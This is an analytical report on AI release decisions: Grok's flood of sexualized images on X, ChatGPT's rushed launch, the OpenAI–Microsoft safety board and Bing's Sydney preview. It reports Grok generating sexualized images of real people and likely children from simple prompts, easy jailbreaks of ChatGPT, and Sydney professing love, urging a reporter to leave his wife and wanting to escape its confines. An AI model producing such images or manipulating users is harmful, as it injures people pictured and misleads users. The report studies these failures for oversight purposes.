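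The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. It counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images, or 65 percent, met this definition. The Center applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images and estimated that about 3 million were sexualized. Its *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the rate as 190 a minute over 11 days.

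The two results are compatible because the Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children and covered two more days. Sampling error explains little of the gap, since in a sample of 20,000 it would shift the Center's 65 percent by less than one percentage point either way. Classifier errors or a stricter definition of sexual content could shift it much more. Neither method tested whether the person pictured had consented, and the Center's definition would have included Musk's own bikini picture.

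The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualized images of likely children in its sample and scaled them up to about 23,000 over 11 days. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before any errors in judging age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 figure a minimum and describes the images as child sexual abuse material. Both descriptions go further than the sample allows, because the figure is an estimate and the Center's definition of "sexualized" is broader than many legal definitions of abuse material.

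### The restrictions of January 2026 and xAI's defense

X first limited the feature on January 8, according to the Times, or January 9, according to The Independent, by allowing only paying users to create or edit images with Grok on X. This greatly reduced the number of images but did not forbid any type of picture. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the change had merely made the abuse profitable.

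Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. On January 14, X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying users (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also blocked all users from generating such images of real people through Grok on X in places where they are illegal.

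Conger and colleagues found that immediately after the new rule, the Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

X blamed the users. A spokesperson told reporters that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot. But the network only hosts a picture that a user uploads, while here the company's own model made the picture and its own account published it. By November the company was making similar arguments. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that SpaceXSI called such content abhorrent and said it had promptly tightened its protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the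 tool. It also said that it takes action against accounts and notifies the police.

In the first weeks, users didn't need elaborate instructions to get around Grok's limits, though some traded them, according to Virginia's complaint. Simple requests worked, and Kapoor gives "put her in underwear" as an example. Any tester who imagined a hostile user should have tried such a request before launch. OpenAI had kept real faces out of DALL·E 2 for its first five months partly to prevent this kind of abuse.

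Virginia also alleges that Grok's published instructions told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. If so, the weakness resulted partly from a choice about how to instruct the model. Robins-Early (2026) reported in September, in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*, that Musk has denied being aware of Grok producing any naked images of minors. His denial does not cover images of minors in underwear or swimwear, which the Center counted.

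The repairs were still incomplete months later. In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, 2026, *X continues to host CSAM content*). ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.) This makes it harder to say how much a test before launch would have achieved. Testers could easily have found the problem. Fixing it completely seems harder than adding a rule about bikinis, but they could still have recommended leaving out the button.

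### Whether X assessed the risks before launch

British and European law both required X to consider the risks before making major changes to its service. Both regulators began investigating within weeks, but as of early December 2026 neither had announced whether X had considered the risks.

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on January 12. Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its assessments of the risks from illegal content and the risks to children before making a significant change to the service. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

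The duty to reassess works as a legal release gate. A significant change triggers it, and the risk assessment provides the evidence. X still decides whether to launch and does not need Ofcom's approval. Ofcom can stop a feature later, through an investigation that usually takes months.

How British law applies to a model also depends on the product around it. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers material that users share with one another or find through a search, and it requires age checks for pornography. It does not generally cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person in private. If the same model made the same image on X and in the Grok app, Ofcom's main rules would therefore apply only on X. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has opened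 its own investigation into how X and xAI handled personal data when they developed and deployed Grok.

Ofcom's case entered a new phase in October, and the regulator is now deciding whether X met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X, but the company has since changed its systems. Ofcom will keep monitoring the age checks and concentrate on illegal content and complaints. The News International, drawing on Reuters, also reports that Grok had still produced sexualized images of people even when users said the people pictured did not consent. If Ofcom believes X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before imposing a fine.

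The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened its case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists a duty to send the Commission a special risk report before deploying features that would critically affect the platform's risks. This duty goes a little further than the British rule, because the regulator would at least get a report before users got the feature. The Commission is investigating whether X complied.

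X may not have treated Grok as a risk. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the law mentions Grok, even though the chatbot was part of the site. One report classes the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X may have interpreted the law as excluding Grok, but Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered it, either as part of X's service or as a related system. The reports don't show whether X wrote a separate assessment of the edit button. If it did, probably very few people worked on it. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. She was still waiting for the result of the Commission's investigation on December 3, more than ten months after it began.

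California acted faster at first. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14. Two days later, he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating sexually explicit images of minors, or of anyone without their consent, and stop helping others to do so (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. The letter cites state laws against such images and against unfair business practices, so Bonta does not need to show that xAI skipped a risk assessment. But on November 23, Barmann wrote in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026) that there had been no news of the investigation since January.

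Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies that same day. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, any profits from the violations, and a court order against further ones. Oregon is asking for much the same. According to Rankin, Virginia accuses the companies of falsely claiming to have safeguards, including in what X told the public in January about its new restrictions. The FTC used a similar argument against Google over Buzz. Virginia also objects to the design of Grok itself. A court will have to decide how far a law about deceiving consumers applies to a feature that the company openly advertised as spicy.

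## ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, nine weeks after dropping the waitlist for DALL·E 2. ChatGPT was free and open to anyone who signed up. The company called it a research preview and expected a modest audience, but it had a million users within five days.

### How OpenAI decided to release a chatbot

Work on the chatbot began in the summer of 2022. Evan Morikawa, an OpenAI engineering manager, told Gergely (2023), in *Inside OpenAI*, that a few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and started trying out product ideas. The result did not excite them. That fall, Sam Altman and other leaders shelved the chatbot to focus on tools for particular fields, according to a Forbes report quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). They reversed the decision in November, after those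 tools failed to catch on inside the company and Stable Diffusion helped set off a boom in public AI tools.

*ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces in full a February 2023 column in which Kevin Roose of The New York Times described how OpenAI changed its plans. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks. The order confused some of them, because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model due in early 2023. But some top executives feared that a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot first, and they thought an older model could bring in feedback for improving GPT-4. The staff had the chatbot ready in 13 days.

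Testers had already been using earlier versions for a few months, so the deadline was less reckless than it sounds. Still, OpenAI seems to have considered what competitors might do when it chose the date, and no published account mentions a test result that prompted the launch.

Most of the doubts employees have described were about whether anyone would care. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and some staff thought a bot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that it "couldn't even do arithmetic". According to a November 2023 article in The Atlantic, a few employees worried instead that OpenAI was poorly equipped to watch over a public chatbot while also preparing GPT-4. The company had only recently installed a tool for monitoring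 how people used its products.

Leaders told staff to treat the release as a "low-key research preview" rather than a product launch. Altman's announcement on Twitter called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release". Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2023). At least one million people used it in less than a week. Employees later had the phrase "low-key research preview" printed on laptop stickers.

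The bets are good evidence that the staff meant the "research preview" label sincerely. But the label reflected only one of the two motives in Roose's account, which was to get feedback. A company can get a great deal of feedback from 10,000 users, but it needs public attention to get ahead of its rivals, which was the other motive.

### Where the figure of 100 million users comes from

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million users in two months, is an outside estimate. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023 and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). They relied partly on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. They also estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users in its first month, according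 to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January*.

OpenAI's own numbers appear to have been much lower. Two people with knowledge of them told Roose in early February that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. UBS cited an average of 13 million different visitors a day in January. Each visitor makes at least one visit, so both daily figures can be right only if they measured different things. Similarweb, for example, might have included people who opened the page but never signed in.

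Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered the 30 million figure much more reliable because Similarweb estimates traffic from information supplied by some browser extensions. He is probably right, although Roose's sources were anonymous and the column does not define a "user". The first firm figure of 100 million came on November 6, 2023, when Altman announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. Weekly use is a stricter measure than monthly use, and ChatGPT reached that number in a little over 11 months.

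Even the lower figure for February was 300 times the highest bet. ChatGPT also grew far faster than Instagram, which took almost a year to reach 10 million users.

When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the post and said it was unwise to advertise such rapid growth. Altman also warned the public against relying on ChatGPT for anything important. OpenAI still did not limit sign-ups, even though the service often ran out of computing power.

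### The checks before the launch

OpenAI relied first on the way it had trained the model. It built ChatGPT from GPT-3.5, a family of language models, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. The launch post (OpenAI, 2022) describes the steps. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained a first version of the chatbot on them. Trainers then ranked several possible answers to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a second program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and adjusted the chatbot to earn better ratings.

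This taught ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests but did much less for accuracy. The post warned that the chatbot sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and that this stage of training had no source of truth to correct it. The method can also reward the wrong qualities. For instance, trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough, so ChatGPT became wordy.

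The second safeguard was the Moderation API, a filter that warned users about some kinds of unsafe content or blocked it. OpenAI expected it to miss some harmful material and flag some harmless material. Users could report both kinds of error through the interface, and a contest offered up to $500 in credits for useful feedback.

People had also tried to make the model misbehave before the launch. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI do what its users want, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that "everybody at OpenAI" took part in this red teaming, along with outside groups. Trusted users tested the chatbot too. But The Atlantic reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Both accounts can be true if staff tested a model without knowing when it would come out, though Leike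 was probably exaggerating.

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT needed to be more factually accurate and safer than other available models, including InstructGPT, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 tuned to follow instructions. "Limited evaluations" suggested that it was a bit better, so OpenAI went ahead with the release. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the unwanted outputs testers had found were all of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced, and that the risk "felt fine" for a research preview.

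Such a standard compares individual answers and doesn't account for how many the system will give. Suppose a new chatbot's answers are half as likely to be dangerous as the old model's, but 100 times as many people use it, each as often as people used the old one. The new chatbot will meet the standard and still give 50 times as many dangerous answers.

OpenAI also set no limit on the number of users, set no point at which growth would prompt another review, and did not check users' ages. It said in its launch post that training had brought "substantial reductions" in harmful and untruthful outputs but gave no test results, so outsiders could not judge how large the reductions were. Heaven's interviews do not mention any review by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Everyone known to have had a say in the decision worked for OpenAI.

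### What the board knew

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, as it briefly did with Sam Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss him, said in a May 2024 podcast, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that its members learned about the launch on Twitter. She gave this as one example of Altman withholding information. She added that on several occasions he gave the directors inaccurate information about the "small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI did have, so they could hardly know how well these worked.

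Toner repeated the account under oath in May 2026, in a video deposition played at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner said she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but the episode led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company.

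Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about a release of that size without any communication. Zilis had reasons to favor Musk's side. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that she works for one of his companies and is the mother of four of his children. "The whole board" is too broad, since Altman and Brockman were also directors and certainly knew. But her main point, that the release came without any communication, matches what Toner had said two years before the trial.

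Tasha McCauley, who voted with Toner to dismiss Altman, testified about resistance to oversight and said that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The report of her testimony does not mention the ChatGPT launch, so her testimony supports Toner's wider complaint rather than this particular example.

OpenAI's replies have mostly not addressed whether anyone told the board. Bret Taylor, who became its chair after the dispute, said in 2024 that he was disappointed that Toner continued to revisit these issues, as Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* reported. He and another new director, Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at the company. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that concerns about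 product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal. They also said ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months. Altman defended his leadership at the trial in May, according to Global News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies in trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

Telling the board in advance might not have changed anything. No reported testimony suggests that OpenAI needed the board's approval for a launch, and the directors would presumably have heard what the staff heard, that ChatGPT was a low-key preview of an old model. Given what people expected at the time, leaving the board out was a smaller lapse than it now appears. But the directors were the only people who could overrule Altman, and they had no chance to ask what would happen if the preview became popular.

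### Whether the earlier model made ChatGPT safe to release

Taylor and Summers's point about the existing model is the best argument for how OpenAI handled the launch. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API for months, and the company had watched how they used it and seen no disaster. Agarwal said that the team did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already in use and "safe enough". Schulman added that the two models scored similarly on standard tests of ability.

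This argument is sound for some dangers. A criminal who could write a little code and wanted help with malware could already have asked GPT-3.5 through the API, and ChatGPT was more likely to refuse. To prevent that kind of misuse by holding back a model, OpenAI would have had to keep GPT-3.5 off the API in the first place.

But OpenAI had never offered the earlier models to the general public. They were mainly for software developers, who built them into their own programs and could add their own limits. ChatGPT needed only a web browser and an account. Within about two months, people were using it for homework and makeshift therapy, and New York City's schools had banned it. OpenAI's experience with developers was little help in predicting how a teenager would use a chatbot at night, or how far someone in distress would trust it.

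The conversation format also changed what people could get from the model. Schulman saw little difference in ability, but he said ChatGPT understood more readily what users wanted and let them reach it by going back and forth. Fedus said the added conversational training had a large positive effect. The back-and-forth that helps honest users also gives dishonest ones more chances to reword a refused request.

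OpenAI knew before the launch that users could jailbreak the model, or trick it into ignoring its rules. Agarwal said in an interview that it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got around refusals. Later in the same interview, she said that users had to try convoluted methods, so the company had not completely missed anything. If her first description is right, the refusals offered weak protection against anyone even slightly persistent.

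The defense is therefore much stronger for the model than for the product. Reviewers would have found little to examine in ChatGPT if only a new model triggered a release review. In a review triggered by a new kind of user, they would have asked about age, emotional reliance and what to do if demand exceeded the company's ability to monitor it. They could have asked these questions without foreseeing a hundred million users.

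Wide release taught OpenAI some things. Schulman admitted he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's political opinions, and said better choices of training data could have reduced the problem. But Agarwal said the chatbot's popularity had mostly made known issues critical. OpenAI learned how often people ran into these faults, but it could probably have learned much of that from a limited release to a few hundred thousand ordinary users.

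### Galactica's three days

Earlier that month, on November 15, Meta had released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works, with a public online demo. Scientists soon posted examples of fluent nonsense, including made-up papers credited to real researchers and an encyclopedia-style article about bears in space. Meta took the demo down after three days. It had also published the model's weights, which remained available.

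Like Galactica, ChatGPT sometimes gave false answers, and both companies warned users about this. The two systems were received differently in large part because of what each company had promised. Meta presented Galactica as a tool for summarizing research and writing scientific articles, which is worse than useless if readers can't trust it. OpenAI promised only a conversation, so a user who got a false answer from ChatGPT could still enjoy the poem or working code that came next.

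According to Roose, some OpenAI staff doubted that ChatGPT would succeed, partly because Galactica had been withdrawn. There is no sign that they also took the withdrawal as a warning to decide in advance what would make them pause their own demo.

Galactica and ChatGPT show why public criticism can't be relied on to stop a bad release. People mocked Galactica, so keeping it open would have hurt Meta's reputation. ChatGPT also invented facts, but it was popular, so closing it would have disappointed millions of users and helped OpenAI's competitors.

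### From preview to product

On February 1, 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI announced a $20 monthly subscription that gave customers faster answers and access at busy times. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) says that the company had released the preview to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses and had since received feedback from millions of people. The company called the subscription a pilot and kept a free version. The subscription helped cover the cost of running ChatGPT, which Altman had put at an average of "single-digit cents" per conversation.

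No published account describes a review that turned the preview into a product. OpenAI kept adding to it, with GPT-4 and plugins in March 2023, web browsing in May, a business version in August and voice in September. Some of these additions had their own beta labels. The group that built OpenAI's products grew from about 30 engineers in the summer of 2022 to 130 by late 2023. As with Gmail, the company and its customers were treating the service as a finished product long before anyone could say when it had become one.

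OpenAI's work on controlling abuse grew after ChatGPT's release. In the first weeks, Agarwal and her colleagues went through the worst examples people had found and discussed how to fix each one. They added successful jailbreaks to the training data and had one chatbot attack another to find more. The Atlantic reported that the surge in traffic repeatedly crashed OpenAI's new monitoring tool and that safety staff struggled to build a system for automatically banning people who kept abusing ChatGPT. Ideally, a company would have both systems working before it opens a chatbot to the public, and a cap on sign-ups would have given OpenAI time to get them working.

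The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had hurried to release because it feared its rivals' chatbots, also put pressure on other companies to speed up their own reviews. Meta employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), while Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of possible harms.

### Italy's block

Italy's government was the first to interrupt ChatGPT's growth. On March 31, 2023, four months after the launch, the country's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked Italian users. The Garante objected that the company had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models and had not properly informed the people whose data it collected. It also criticized the lack of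 an age check and ChatGPT's false statements about real people. Eleven days before the announcement, a software bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and had exposed some subscribers' payment details.

OpenAI restored the service on April 28. By then it had expanded its privacy information, given people in Europe a way to object to the use of their data for training, and begun asking users in Italy to confirm their age, though children could still lie. The company made these changes in four weeks under an order, having made none of them in the previous four months. As with Google Buzz, a reviewer could have asked for most of them before the launch, but only technical testing could have found the bug.

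The case continued long after Italians regained access. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was disproportionate at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The temporary block had a more definite effect on the product than the fine did, since OpenAI lost its Italian users for a month.

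### ChatGPT's audience in late 2026

OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than a billion active users in July, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The July figure covers all of the company's AI services, so it is not directly comparable with the February one. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans.

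These numbers come from OpenAI and are firmer than the UBS estimate, but they may still count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites OpenAI's own study, which lists multiple accounts, devices and cookies as possible sources of duplicates. Even if a quarter of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, 900 million people would be using ChatGPT each week, 9,000 times the highest guess in the betting pool.

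## GPT-4, Bing and the Deployment Safety Board

Before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of their most powerful models. ChatGPT did not need the board's approval, and OpenAI considers GPT-4 the first model that did. In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India without that approval. Over the following year, people at OpenAI disagreed about what the board had approved and what it had to review.

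### What the safety board could decide

Both companies described the board in statements for Britain's AI Safety Summit in the fall of 2023. Microsoft said its procedures dated to 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. For each review, staff documented in detail the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The evidence included adversarial testing and, in some cases, evaluations by outsiders.

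OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy such a model. The board ruled only on deployment, not on whether to train a model. The word "approves" suggests that a refusal was binding. But in describing the board, neither company mentioned a penalty for deploying without approval or explained how the board would find out.

The companies did not name the board's members or say what the thresholds were, how many votes an approval needed, or who judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. The last omission matters most, because whoever makes that judgment can decide that no review is necessary.

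If GPT-4 was the first eligible model, then GPT-3.5, the basis of ChatGPT, fell below the threshold. The threshold apparently did not depend on the number of users. Microsoft partly covered this gap by separately reviewing each product, after the board had considered the model, to check whether the product's own safeguards worked.

### Microsoft's test in India

A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020. Microsoft's code name for the chatbot was Sydney. In late 2022, the company tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval.

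Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. The evidence that the tests used GPT-4 is Microsoft's own admission, which it had no obvious reason to make unless it was true.

The fullest account of how OpenAI's directors found out is an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. As Tasha McCauley left a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the reporters that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

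Madhyamam, summarizing the same investigation, reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, Microsoft broke the rule, and the complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the directors. He may not have known yet, since Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the deployment at the time. However, someone at the company must have known of the plan to advise against it.

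### Three features and one approval

That winter, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the documents and found that the board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts this in a summary of a book excerpt by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts.

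This claim comes from reporting rather than testimony, but it concerns whether a document records an approval, so it depends less on memory than most accounts of what people said in meetings. The episode also fits Toner's broader complaint that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety procedures, though she may have had other occasions in mind.

A busy chief executive might innocently mistake a pending request for an approved one when several features are under review at once. That mistake is harder to make about two features out of three, particularly when everyone knows they are controversial.

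OpenAI's directors were hearing about the safety board's decisions from the head of the company, which wanted to release the features. They could have avoided relying on him by having the safety board send them its rulings directly. This would also have made the missing approval for India easier to notice.

### Murati's testimony about an exemption

In 2023 Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave conflicting accounts of whether a new model needed a review. The model was reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November.

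The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI saw Murati's video deposition on May 6, 2026. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared the model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury*. The lawyer had asked for the answer "as you understand it", according to the news site TechYes (2026), so she was giving her own understanding.

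She came to that understanding after talking to Altman and then checking with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, whose account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the safety board reviewed the model anyway, according to AI Directory.

Murati's account is stronger evidence than the reports about India and the three features, because she took part in the conversation and was under oath. She now runs a rival AI company, so she may have a motive to criticize Altman. But Khaleej Times reported that she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. She called her criticism of him "completely management related".

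There was some case for exempting GPT-4 Turbo from review, since the safety board had already reviewed GPT-4 and a lawyer might have read the rules as covering only models with substantially greater abilities. But even a modest update can cause regressions, and a rule that is open to that reading gives executives a reason to look for a convenient legal opinion. The review went ahead because Murati doubted what she had heard and checked it.

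On May 7, the day after the jury heard from Murati, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about a different version of events. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

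Schizer was a paid expert on how nonprofits are run, and The Mendocino Voice explains that his role was to give opinions on facts that Molo still had to prove. His answer is therefore not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review. If Murati was talking about the same model, her testimony contradicts Molo's assumption that OpenAI skipped the review, but supports his assumption that Altman made a false statement about whether the model needed one.

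### Altman's defense and the verdict

Altman testified on May 12 that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and that he regretted what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." Molo then listed people who had accused Altman of dishonesty, including Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman disputed how Molo described some of the testimony and said that trust between him and the board had broken down. In the exchanges KTVU reported, he gave no specific answer about India, the three features or the legal department.

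OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who leads the safety committee of its current board. Kolter testified that he had not seen the company put profit ahead of safety and that about 200 people there work on safety. But he became a director in August 2024, so he could not speak from experience about 2022 or 2023. He told Fortune (2025) that his committee can request delays to releases, but he would not say whether it had ever halted one.

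The law firm WilmerHale found that safety concerns did not cause Altman's dismissal. That could be correct even if he misinformed the directors about the safety board, because they might have fired him for dishonesty in general. The firm briefed directors orally and, as Mowshowitz notes, released no report, so outsiders cannot check how closely it looked at these episodes.

On May 18 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because he had missed the filing deadline, the court made no finding on whether Altman had misled anyone about a safety review. It might not have made one even if he had sued in time, since the jury could have decided his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment without settling what Altman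 told Murati.

### Bing's preview and the Sydney conversations

Microsoft presented a new version of Bing with a built-in chatbot on February 7, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft called it a preview and required people to join a waitlist. News reports described the audience as limited, but within two weeks the company had admitted more than a million people in 169 countries. In March it disclosed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4.

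Microsoft had prepared more for Bing's chatbot than OpenAI is known to have prepared for ChatGPT. It later said that it had red teamed the model extensively with OpenAI, then carried out numerous rounds on Bing itself. Some testers attacked the chatbot, while others looked for problems an ordinary user might run into. Microsoft built measurements for jailbreaks, harmful content and claims that the sources didn't support. It also added content filters and links to the websites behind each answer.

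The preview became famous for a different kind of fault, the chatbot's disturbing replies. On February 14, Kevin Roose of The New York Times talked to it for two hours. It told him that its name was Sydney and that it wanted to escape its confines as a search engine, according to Fortune (2023). It also declared its love for him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Roose admitted he had been trying to push it out of its comfort zone. Other early users also reported mistakes and disturbing replies, and Microsoft responded that the search engine was still a work in progress, according to ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress*.

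Within days Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, as described in Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one strange answer makes another more likely. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the further a user teases the system down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. The cap stopped this buildup after five turns without any retraining, but it also cut off people with good reasons for a long conversation, such as planning a complicated trip.

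The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing a chatbot built on the unfinished GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Lokmat Times adds that OpenAI urged Microsoft to move slowly and said it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange responses. Some people at Microsoft worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing.

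The warning was fairly accurate, although OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a slower Bing release, since Bing would compete with ChatGPT. Microsoft needed the joint safety board's approval to deploy GPT-4, so OpenAI could use the board to do more than advise. In their statements, the companies do not say how the board ruled on Bing or whether OpenAI raised its doubts there. OpenAI wrote that it had learned "valuable lessons" from the review of GPT-4, but it did not list them.

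### Whether Microsoft needed a public launch to find the fault

Microsoft defended the preview as a necessary test. Scott told Roose that problems such as those in their conversation "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, also told Axios that month, "You have to get it out and test it with people," as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Decoder suggested more broadly that large AI models may benefit society only if companies develop them together with the public.

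The reports from India weaken Scott's claim. Users there had complained of similar behavior from Sydney in November 2022, about three months before Roose's conversation. It is unclear which model each user had, since Microsoft had also tested older ones. But the complaints were reason enough to test the new version for hostility before offering it to a million people.

They also partly support Mehdi, because users rather than laboratory testers seem to have discovered the problem. But a trial in one country was enough to reveal it, and Microsoft could have learned about it by reading the complaints.

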